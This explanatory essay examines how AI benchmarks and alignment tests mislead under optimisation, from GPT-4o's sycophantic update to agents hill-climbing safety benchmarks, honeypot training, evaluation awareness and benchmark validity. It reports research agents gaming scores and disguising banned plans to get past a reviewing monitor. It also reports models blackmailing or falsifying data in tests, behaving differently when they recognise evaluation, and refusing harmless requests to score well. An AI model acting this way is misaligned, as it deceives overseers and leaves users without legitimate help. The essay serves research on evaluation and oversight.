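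When Arena adjusted its ratings for tone and emojis as well as formatting, Grok-3 and the experimental Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7, which writes more soberly, rose. Positive tone still had a strong effect when Arena left formatting out of the calculation.

The 64% figure shows that training a model on votes like these would reward enthusiasm, whether or not the answers got any better. It doesn't estimate how often people prefer a flattering answer to an honest one, because a warm answer can still tell users that they are wrong. Models may also write more cheerfully when they have good news to report, such as a working solution.

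### The evidence OpenAI overruled

OpenAI had four kinds of evidence before the launch. Its *offline evaluations*, fixed sets of test questions on topics such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. Its safety tests focused on direct harm by malicious users. An *A/B test*, in which a small share of users get the new version and the rest keep the old one, suggested that people liked the update. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some said it felt slightly off.

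OpenAI overruled those staff, whose doubts were subjective and rather vague. They had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o before, but in this round nobody named it as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But two sets of numbers were favourable. OpenAI writes that it launched because of the positive signals from users who had tried the model, and that "this was the wrong call". Willison (2025) considers this the biggest mistake in the affair.

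The offline and A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy, but none of the tests a model had to pass before release measured it, so good offline results were little evidence that the update wasn't sycophantic. The A/B test measured users' reactions partly by counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-up, so a good result was likely whether the model had become more helpful or only more flattering. The test also recorded preferences and patterns of use, but a flattering model might well do better on those too. Only the testers' impressions were both relevant to the model's manner and independent of the new training signal.

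The episode doesn't show that a company should always side with its testers. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless, so it is hard to know how much weight a vague doubt deserves. But delaying the launch to find out what was bothering them would have done little harm compared with releasing the model to hundreds of millions of people.

By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring early use and feedback, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

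OpenAI then changed its launch rules to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and bad personality, as reasons to block a release. It also committed to blocking launches based on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It began adding sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early and comment on them. OpenAI had expected this update to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance, and it concluded that it should treat no launch as small.

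### A ranking and a reward

Meta and OpenAI both relied on people's immediate reactions, but used them differently. On Chatbot Arena, companies made variants and kept the ones that voters preferred. Choosing among 27 variants is weak optimisation by itself, like best-of-n sampling with whole models instead of answers, though Meta had also tuned its experimental version for human preference. In ChatGPT, users' reactions became part of the reward, so training could repeatedly adjust the model towards approval without anyone choosing a more flattering version. In the reward-model experiments, the gold score eventually fell under this kind of repeated training while the proxy score kept rising.

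Outsiders could investigate the ranking because Meta published the weights of its released model, which let LMArena test it against the same opponents, and because the site releases some of its data, which let Singh and colleagues study the contests. But nobody outside OpenAI could examine the reward signals or the A/B results, so most of what the public knows about them comes from OpenAI's account.

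The repairs also differ. Arena has mostly changed the measure, by adjusting votes for style and adding a separate check of facts, while OpenAI changed who can stop a launch. OpenAI did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It still calls them a useful signal, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. If training rewards flattery again, the new tests and the testers will have to catch it before release.

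## Alignment benchmarks: when the score improves and the behaviour may not

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI began to test new models for sycophancy before release. Researchers have written tests for many other *alignment failures*, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions or its users' interests, such as by deceiving someone or helping with a crime. Each test gives developers another score to raise, but a model that learns to pass it may still misbehave in other situations. A misleading score can do harm because developers may rely on it when deciding whether to release a model.

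### Agents that climb safety benchmarks

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that worked on ten alignment failures. The project came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to improve small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel, for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip. A separate program scored the result and posted it to a leaderboard, which all five agents consulted before their next attempt. The agents could see which benchmarks they were optimising for, but not the test questions. The rules barred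 them from training on benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model.

Each failure had three to five hill-climbing benchmarks. For each one, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement, or *headroom*, the training had achieved:

headroom closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of its headroom, and a negative share means training made the model worse. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Suppose a method closes 90% of the headroom on two benchmarks and 10% on a third. The ordinary average is 63%, but the geometric mean is 43%. If it closes none of the headroom on the third, the overall score is zero regardless of the other two.

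The table shows the best score for each failure, along with a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw.

| Failure | Behaviour under test | Headroom closed | Held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the user's real goal | 96% | Text adventures that reward unethical choices |
| Deception | Saying something it knows is false when under pressure | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
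| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output | 79% | An agent that uses tools |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | A new family of disguises |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape what it writes | 60% | Stories about new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or misusing personal information | 57% | A regulation left out of the climb |
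| Power seeking | Grabbing needless advantages | 41% | New games from a climbed benchmark |
| Hallucination | Making claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | Checking summaries for consistency |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | Repeated pressure to accept a false premise |

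For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. This evidence is weaker for power seeking and privacy, because their held-out tests come from the same benchmarks that the agents optimised against, with different games or a different law, and could share those benchmarks' faults.

Chen and colleagues then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, so they needed a further check on the methods they chose. They used Petri, an automated audit in which one model generates a new scenario and has a conversation of one, three or five turns with the model under test. A judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most harmful. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length. They also improved held-out scores when applied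 to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

The audit is a good check because it has no fixed questions and was not used to choose these methods. But the agents, the auditor and the judge were all Claude models, so the audit could miss a fault that Claude models tend to overlook.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety research to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of hill-climbing. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so luck probably raised it.

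### What the capability gate let through

Training against a failure can damage a model in other ways, so the researchers tested every trained model on 300 questions from MMLU, 200 mathematics problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions about its answer. They rejected a method if the 95% confidence interval for any of these scores lay entirely below the original model's.

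With so few questions, the intervals are wide. Chen and colleagues estimate that a method could lose up to about 11 to 13 points on a benchmark and still pass. The winning methods lowered the IFEval score on all ten failures, by between 9.5 and 12 points on five of them. The method for reward hacking, which had the highest safety score, also lost 10 points in mathematics.

Any one of these declines could be due to chance, but all ten together are hard to explain that way. If training had no effect on instruction-following and the results were independent, all ten would fall about once in a thousand times. The true odds are less extreme because some of the results share a model and all of them share the same prompts, but training probably still made instruction-following worse.

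A pass-or-fail gate gives an agent no reason to preserve capability beyond the limit. If giving up 10 points of instruction-following raises the safety score, the agent gains by doing so. One agent added a training technique to the shared survey and recommended it as an easy way to "buy back capability margin". Chen and colleagues say that the gate rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't show that capability is unchanged. The gate also covers only three abilities, so the methods may have harmed others that nobody measured.

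### One benchmark or several

To test whether hill-climbing on several benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues gave one team of agents a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the headroom on it. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, which the team had never seen, the same method closed −11.9% and 2.0% of the headroom, making the model slightly worse on one and barely changing it on the other. The method's geometric mean over all three benchmarks would have been zero.

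The researchers repeated the experiment on a larger scale with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's refusals. Each of three teams of eight agents optimised for a different benchmark, and together they trained and scored 453 methods.

| Benchmark climbed | Headroom closed by the median agent's best method |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% |

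Chen and colleagues then tested each team's winner on three measures the team had not optimised for: the other two benchmarks and a check that the model still answers harmless questions. For every team, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1, with one measure rising and two falling.

The ordinary jailbreak team is a useful comparison because it worked on the same small model, Phi-4-mini. It optimised for HarmBench and two kinds of JailbreakBench attack together, and its best method did improve the score on the held-out benchmark StrongREJECT. A trick that works against one style of attack probably fails against another, so a method that raises every score is more likely to work by making the model recognise harmful requests.

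The single-benchmark runs also exposed a simpler shortcut. HarmBench and StrongREJECT reward a model for refusing harmful requests, so a model that refuses everything scores very well on both. An extra gate rejected methods that made models refuse too many harmless requests. The rejected methods had closed 80.1% of the headroom on HarmBench, compared with 28.6% for the accepted ones. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. One rejected model answered only 6% of harmless requests, although the gate required 58%. Without the gate, the leaderboard would have favoured models that refused many harmless requests.

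Each of these benchmarks, taken alone, was therefore a wrong measure of resistance to jailbreaks. But the experiments compare one benchmark with three to five, so they don't establish how many are enough. The benchmarks also don't have to come from different sources. All three deception scores came from parts of a single benchmark, MASK, and the improvement still carried over to another benchmark. Chen and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmarks would produce general improvements, and recommend hill-climbing on as many as possible.

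### How much of the climb reached the audit

A method can carry over to new tests even if part of its score does not. For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues ranked all the methods that passed the gate and had a positive score. They then chose four methods spanning each ranking and ran 100 audits of each method. Lower audit scores indicate safer behaviour.

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
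|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The method in the middle of the leaderboard improved the audit scores almost as much as the winner did. On prompt injection, the winner lowered the audit score by 6.6 points and the middle method lowered it by 6.2. On deception, the winner did no better than the middle method, with a margin of error of about 0.6 points on each. The method at the bottom improved its benchmark score but made deception significantly worse than it was with no training.

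The top half of the climb may have added so little for several reasons. When many methods are compared, the best score is usually partly due to luck. The best methods may also have learned features of the benchmarks that don't matter in conversation. For prompt injection, the audit score had little room to improve, since the lowest possible score is 1, but that can't explain the result for deception.

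Chen and colleagues present the pattern as a question for further work. With four methods for each of two failures, they can't tell whether the audit gains stopped or just slowed. In the reward-model experiments, the true score peaked and then dropped, but the audits show no clear drop at the top of the leaderboard.

The mismatch was clearer in another of their experiments, where agents working on sycophancy and power seeking could train a method only if a model judged it surprising enough. On sycophancy, this search reached a higher benchmark score than the ordinary search, but its best-scoring method did worse in the audit and was only slightly safer than the untrained model. On power seeking, the two searches reached similar benchmark scores, but the surprising method was far safer in the audit. These are single runs, but the benchmarks did not identify the safer of two strong methods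 in either case.

Some agents tried to raise the score without improving the method. After the runs, a monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods and confirmed cheating in 39. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A company that enters identical variants on Arena benefits from chance in the same way. Other agents wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format, or disguised a banned plan so that the reviewer would approve it. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. The monitor may have missed better-hidden attempts, though Chen and colleagues say these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

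In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. It needed only about 2,400 training examples. This time the agent was optimising for the Petri score, so the score could no longer serve as an independent check. The result is promising, but it is weaker evidence of safer behaviour than the audits of the small models.

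### Training on answers or on reasons

Anthropic had already seen a good test score fail to carry over in its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied *honeypots*, fictional situations that tempt a model to do something wrong. In one, an AI system reads company emails and learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of trials across honeypots for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

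The researchers first tried training on situations much like the test. They generated thousands of new honeypots and kept the transcripts in which the model did nothing wrong. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated better answers by instructing the model to consider ethics and rules carefully, and removed those instructions before training. The model still acted correctly in these transcripts but explained its reasons more often, and the rate fell to about 3%.

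The most efficient training data was quite different from the test. In these conversations the user, rather than the model, faces a dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and the model gives advice. Claude wrote the answers and then revised them to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

| Training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
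|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, right action only | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Honeypots, with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows have about the same honeypot score, but they differ on Anthropic's broader automated assessment, which covers many other situations. On that assessment, the model trained on advice had the lowest overall rate of misbehaviour. Training on honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out measures of this kind. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

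The same thing seems to have happened in a released model. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations very different from those honeypots, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is less reliable than the controlled experiments.

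Making the training data look unlike the test was not enough, because the content of the answers also mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the final revision of the advice, the honeypot rate was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about AI systems that behave well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few if any of the stories involved blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues believe that teaching principles works better than showing good behaviour alone, and that doing both works best, but they say they don't fully understand why.

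They think it is sensible to train directly on some narrow faults, such as weakness to a particular jailbreak. Blackmail was different because they saw it as a symptom of a much wider fault.

The honeypots influenced the work even when no training example resembled them, because the researchers used honeypot scores to compare many versions of their data. This is also hill-climbing, though a milder form than training on the test.

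### Selecting with a detector or training on it

A short calculation shows how much that difference could matter. Suppose a developer has a long list of ideas for training a model, and 10% of them produce an aligned one. They also have a misalignment detector, a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

The developer could keep the detector out of training, train a model with an idea chosen at random, and test the model only at the end. If it fails, the developer discards it and tries another idea. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 would also pass. A model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, five times the original rate. Since 18% of models pass, the developer would need to train between five and six on average to get one that passes.

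Alternatively, the developer could penalise the model during training whenever it fails the test. Suppose a tiny change to a misaligned model's weights is enough to make it pass. Training will probably make that change before it makes the much larger one needed to align the model. Nearly every model then passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10%. Unlike the 50%, this figure depends on how training changes the model as well as on arithmetic.

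Bayes' rule covers both cases:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

Before the test, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9. With a detector that was not used in training, a pass multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9, which makes them even. If training teaches every misaligned model to pass, the multiplier falls to about 1 and a pass provides almost no evidence of alignment.

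One objection is that the ideas may succeed or fail together, since they come from the same people and rest on the same assumptions. In an extreme case, there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy and every idea works, and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if the first fails and the second passes, the chance is only 10%, because the failure suggests that alignment is hard, even if the developer discards the failed model. If the first two fail and the third passes, the chance is about 1%. A developer who keeps trying until something passes would then do no better on average than one who never tested.

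The starting numbers may also be too optimistic. If only 1% of ideas work, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment from 1% to 2%. Using several tests would help if their errors were independent. With the same 1% base rate, passing two such tests of the original quality would raise the chance to 45%. But the developer would have to train about 56 models to find one that passed both, and nobody can afford to do that with the largest models.

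Another objection is that no detector is completely separate from training. Developers already reward honesty and train on examples of good behaviour, which overlap with any sensible test of alignment. Removing the overlapping training would keep the test informative but might produce worse models. Training on a test can even be the better choice if it makes enough models aligned. Suppose it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% but made the test useless. A passing model would then have a 60% chance of being aligned, compared with 50% if developers had not trained on the test.

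The results of Kutasov and colleagues are consistent with this analysis. Training on honeypots made the honeypot test less informative and did little to improve the model's behaviour elsewhere. The model itself seems to have improved when it was trained on advice instead, and the test remained more informative because the model had not practised on anything similar.

In practice, developers usually look at which ideas scored well and try more like them, as Chen and colleagues' agents did. The teams that optimised for a single benchmark used only its scores to guide their search and never trained on its questions, but the winning methods still failed to generalise. Keeping a detector out of training therefore protects it for a while, but a long enough search guided by its scores can find the same shortcuts that training would.

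### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it can recognise tests, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*, it may behave well only during them, and hill-climbing could reward it for getting better at recognising them. Researchers usually measure this awareness by looking for remarks about being tested in the model's written reasoning, so they can miss awareness that the model doesn't put into words.

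OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on more than 54,000 coding tasks that the company reconstructed from its employees' work. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown such awareness, the reduction was about 57%, which suggests that awareness expressed in the reasoning doesn't explain the improvement.

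Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found remarks about being evaluated much more often in its own tests of Astra. They appeared in 50.6% of samples at the model's highest reasoning setting. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because of Astra's awareness of being evaluated and because Apollo had only three days for testing. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 remarks on being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

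Awareness of being tested can make a model look worse as well as better. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges, and in some of them the model attacked targets outside the exercise. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes spotted real errors in the simulation. If it attacked only because it knew that nobody could be harmed, the attacks would be weak evidence of how it would behave on a real network. The institute didn't yet know whether that was the reason.

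OpenAI suggests treating tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded much like contaminated tests. The comparison is good, although the usual remedy for contamination, writing new questions, may not work here. New questions help against memorised answers, but a model can recognise a new test if it is artificial in the same way as the old ones. In their experiments with larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that increased evaluation awareness, which at least stops agents from gaining points through awareness that is visible.

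### A progress metric for auditing

Better detectors would help in all of these cases, but alignment researchers have no agreed way to measure their progress in building them. People who design network architectures can check how well a model predicts text for a given amount of computing power. Some researchers want a comparable measure for *alignment auditing*, which means examining a model for hidden faults.

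They propose building models with known faults and having an AI agent look for them. For example, researchers might secretly train a model to flatter whatever system grades it. They then give the auditing agent a new tool, such as a way to search the model's training data, and measure how much more often the agent finds the fault. With an AI agent, they can repeat the test many times and compare different tools on the same models. This is harder with human auditors, who know the answer after the first attempt.

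Optimising for this score is also less dangerous than optimising for a model's own alignment score, because it favours better tools for finding faults and does not select for audited models that hide them.

Critics reply that a bad metric is worse than none, because it draws a field towards the wrong problem. They add that deep scientific advances often change which questions seem important, so nobody could have chosen the right metric beforehand. Defenders accept that most metrics would be harmful but think this one could be useful if researchers develop it carefully. They also point out that solving a problem nobody else can solve is good evidence of real insight.

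Good test models are slow to build, and few exist. Auditors often find a planted fault either almost always or almost never, so a small rise in the average may mean little. The greatest worry is that planted faults may be unlike natural ones. Current models often hide their aims poorly, and questioning them can be enough to expose a hidden aim. A tool that does well against such models might fail against one that hides its aims well.

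Developers could reduce this problem by including models whose faults nobody planted. The sycophantic GPT-4o is an obvious candidate, since its users identified the fault within days. If an auditing agent with no information about the episode could find the same fault before release, that would be better evidence than finding another planted fault.

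## How developers can revise a success criterion

When a second check contradicts a score, the check may be wrong. Developers can test for this by running the check on proven work, as METR did with human fixes that projects had already merged. They can also calculate whether the disagreement is larger than chance would produce.

### Finding the fault

If the disagreement holds up, the repair depends on its cause.

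| Fault | Evidence for it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty scoring | Experts who mark the same answers again get a different score | Correct the key, tests or grader, and rescore earlier results |
| Worn-out measure | The marking holds up, but the score drops on new questions of the same kind and difficulty | Refresh the questions and close any leaks |
| Wrong measure | The score holds up on new questions, but a system without the target property can earn it too, or the system disappoints in real use | Restate the goal and choose a measure that fits it |

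It makes sense to work down the table, because re-marking a sample of answers takes much less work than writing new questions, and rethinking the goal usually takes the most. A test can have all three faults, as SWE-bench did, and fixing one does not fix the others. For example, writing new Winograd sentences would not have fixed that test, because the shortcuts also worked on unpublished sentences.

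Developers can mistake extra difficulty for wear if the new questions are harder, as the new ImageNet pictures probably were. An older model that cannot have trained on either set is a useful control. Suppose it scores 60% on the old questions and 55% on the new ones, while the latest model scores 90% and 70%. Extra difficulty probably explains no more than 5 points of the latest model's 20-point drop, and exposure to the old questions is the most likely cause of the rest.

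Developers can get more direct evidence with AI agents, because they can read the record of each run. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) check whether a shortcut was within the agent's reach, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. They call a score misleading only if all three hold, since an agent may, for instance, open a hidden file and then ignore it. In one task, which asked for an efficient way to sort a list, an agent submitted a published solution, showed no sign of having searched for its own, and got full marks.

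Developers can measure how much a shortcut inflates a score by subtracting the score on the same task without it. Shao and colleagues examined 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks. Where they could make this comparison, the gap was between 0.45 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those figures cover only runs that used a shortcut, so the effect on a whole benchmark can be much smaller. For example, Opus 4.8 lost 14 points on SWE-Bench Pro after Cursor closed the leaks.

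### Attacking a measure before adopting it

OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro only after recommending it, but developers can do much of this work before they adopt a test. To find what a test leaves out, shash42 suggests imagining a model that has trained on many similar examples until it scores 90%, and then asking what that model would still be unable to do.

MMMU Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, does badly on this test. According to shash42, a model can answer at least half of its questions correctly without the image. Designers of multiple-choice benchmarks often invent the wrong options, and the right one can stand out. To measure how much the options give away, shash42 and colleagues trained a very simple classifier on the answer choices alone. A stronger model might find more clues, so the classifier's score is a minimum estimate. The first 50 points of a model's score on MMMU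 Pro are therefore not evidence that it can read images, though a model that scores 90% may well be good at it.

PostTrainBench has a less obvious shortcut. An AI agent gets ten hours, one powerful graphics chip and web access to improve a small language model, and people read its score as a sign of how close AI is to improving itself. Ten hours on one chip is too little for most kinds of training, so the most promising method is to download a stronger model's written reasoning and train the small model to imitate it. The two agents that led the benchmark when shash42 wrote, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2, did this in most runs. A developer at the frontier can't use this method, because there is no stronger model to copy. The benchmark therefore partly measures whether an agent knows which recent model to imitate.

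Contrary to some designers, shash42 argues that a shortcut current models don't use is harmless only until people start to compete on the test. Looking for shortcuts beforehand also takes little effort. A designer can train a small model on the test, ask specialists how they would raise the score, or give a coding agent the code and data and ask it for exploits. In one of shash42's own projects, asking a coding agent led the team to rethink the whole evaluation.

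A test can survive a weak attack and still fail a stronger one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes 16 test items meant to measure what a person adds when they may use AI. The researchers first tried each item against a "plain copier", who pastes the task into a model and hands in the result. Ten items held up, but only three of those held up in every condition against the strongest low-effort strategies the researchers could devise. Small edits can also weaken a test. Some items rely on the model leaving in a fault that a careful person would remove. When the researchers added six facts to the materials for one of these, the model left in the fault 4 times out of 10 instead of 9, although the facts made no difference to the human task. Developers should therefore attack a test again after editing it.

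### Naming the property and its parts

An attacker needs to know what a test is for to tell what counts as a shortcut. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that 78.2% defined the property they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" are. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 27.0% took at least some of their questions from whatever was readily available. Only 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

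The review ends by recommending that designers define the property they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative tasks, disclose the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse errors and justify the claims they base on the score. The first two recommendations matter most when the measure itself is wrong. In 61.2% of the papers reviewed, the property was a composite, and Bean and colleagues advise testing each part separately.

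Word problems in the GSM8K benchmark, for example, require reading, reasoning and arithmetic. The benchmark's designers gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic mistakes would not count against its reasoning, but other developers who run the test may not. Bean and colleagues would build the calculator into the test, or accept an expression such as 12 × 7 + 5 as the answer. They would also label how much reading and how much reasoning each problem requires. If a new model improved only on the problems that are hard to read, the developer could then infer that its reasoning had probably not changed.

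Finding representative tasks is harder than it looks. Exams that ban calculators use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on these exams doesn't predict how well it will do with larger numbers.

Statistics can help check whether the parts are separate. Kearns uses two ideas from psychology. Scores on tests of the same property should correlate with one another (*convergent validity*), and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other properties (*discriminant validity*). Suppose two arithmetic tests have a correlation of 0.9 across many models, but each also has a correlation of 0.9 with a reading test. These correlations give no evidence that the arithmetic tests measure arithmetic in particular.

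Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, proposes a stricter audit. The designer states the claimed ability, explains the theory behind it, works out what a system needs to have it, and then asks whether a system without those things could still pass. If so, the test fails the audit. The last step is useful even to someone who rejects the theory. But the Winograd designers asked that question and wrongly concluded that a program without common sense would fail. Developers therefore also need to try to build a system that passes the test without the ability.

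Writing definitions takes little besides time, but it can't settle a dispute about what harmlessness is. The review also didn't test whether benchmarks that follow its advice remain more valid than others once developers optimise for them. Its figures depend on judgement too, since reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately.

### Expert judgement of whole outputs

Some properties are difficult to split into parts that a computer can mark. A good legal memo has to be accurate, complete, well organised and suited to the client, and a lawyer judges these together. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built around such judgements. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from their own work in 44 occupations. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. For a public set of 220 tasks, other experts in the same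 occupation compared the AI's work with a human professional's without knowing which was which.

Graders rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models, at least as good as the human's 47.6% of the time. Today's models are far stronger, but the results still show that presentation can move the score, as it does on Arena. Claude did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files carefully, its win rate rose by 5 points, partly because the instruction removed stray black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs. A client would care about the squares too, so removing them was a real improvement. Experts are better able to catch polished errors than Arena's visitors are, because they know the subject and spend over an hour on each comparison.

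The main drawback is that each comparison takes an expert about an hour. With three samples per task and three graders per sample, each model needs 1,980 comparisons, or about a year's full-time work. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between two experts. The automated grader is useful for a quick estimate, but a developer who optimises for its ratings is training on a reward model, with the problems that Gao and colleagues measured.

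Averaging experts' judgments can make them more reliable, even when two experts agree only 71% of the time. If every comparison has a right answer and experts err independently, that level of agreement means each expert is right about 82% of the time, and a majority of three would be right about 92% of the time. Averaging does not remove errors that experts share, such as a bias toward tidy formatting.

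The tasks are also simpler than a job. Each one comes with full instructions and allows one attempt, with no colleague to ask. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the instructions left out some context. The graders could also sometimes guess which model had written a response, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

### Consistency as well as best-case success

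An average can hide how often a system fails at something it can do. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. A model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly in each of four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

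The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but under the stricter rule they passed an average of only 85.8% of the families, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Under a lenient rule that counts success in any of several attempts, all five scored 100%. A developer who looked only at the lenient score would think there was nothing left to improve.

The two strictest figures also show what kind of failure remains. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% on a single try and passed 92.4% of the families. If its errors were random, it would have passed only about 70% of the families, because passing requires 16 right answers in a row. Its errors must therefore cluster in a few families, which a developer can study. Kelly and colleagues made this easier by writing each question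 to test one narrow ability. They found that 73% of all wrong answers came from visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped much less than it did with text.

Consistency matters most when an agent works alone. An agent that gets each step right 97.8% of the time will complete a 20-step task correctly about 64% of the time, if every step must be right, its errors are independent and it never catches them. Measuring consistency takes more work than a single run, because each question has to be asked several times, as Kelly and colleagues did.

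The exam's scores can mislead in two ways. First, the designers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once, so the scores overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Second, people also get questions wrong. According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models' single-attempt scores.

A strict rule also gives no protection against a shortcut that always works. The jailbreak-resistant model that refused nearly everything was very consistent.

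### When to retire a measure

Developers are poorly placed to judge whether a test has stopped working while their own model leads it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, recommend that designers write down, before launch, what result will lead them to revise, expand or retire a benchmark. Their proposed trigger is *saturation*, the point at which scores no longer reliably distinguish the best models. If the test was valid, saturation near the top of the scale means that models have mastered the task, and developers can move on to a harder goal.

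To measure it, Akhtar and colleagues take the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and divide it by the standard error of that gap, which gives R. Their index is

saturation = exp(−R²)

The saturation index is 1 when the five models tie and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7.

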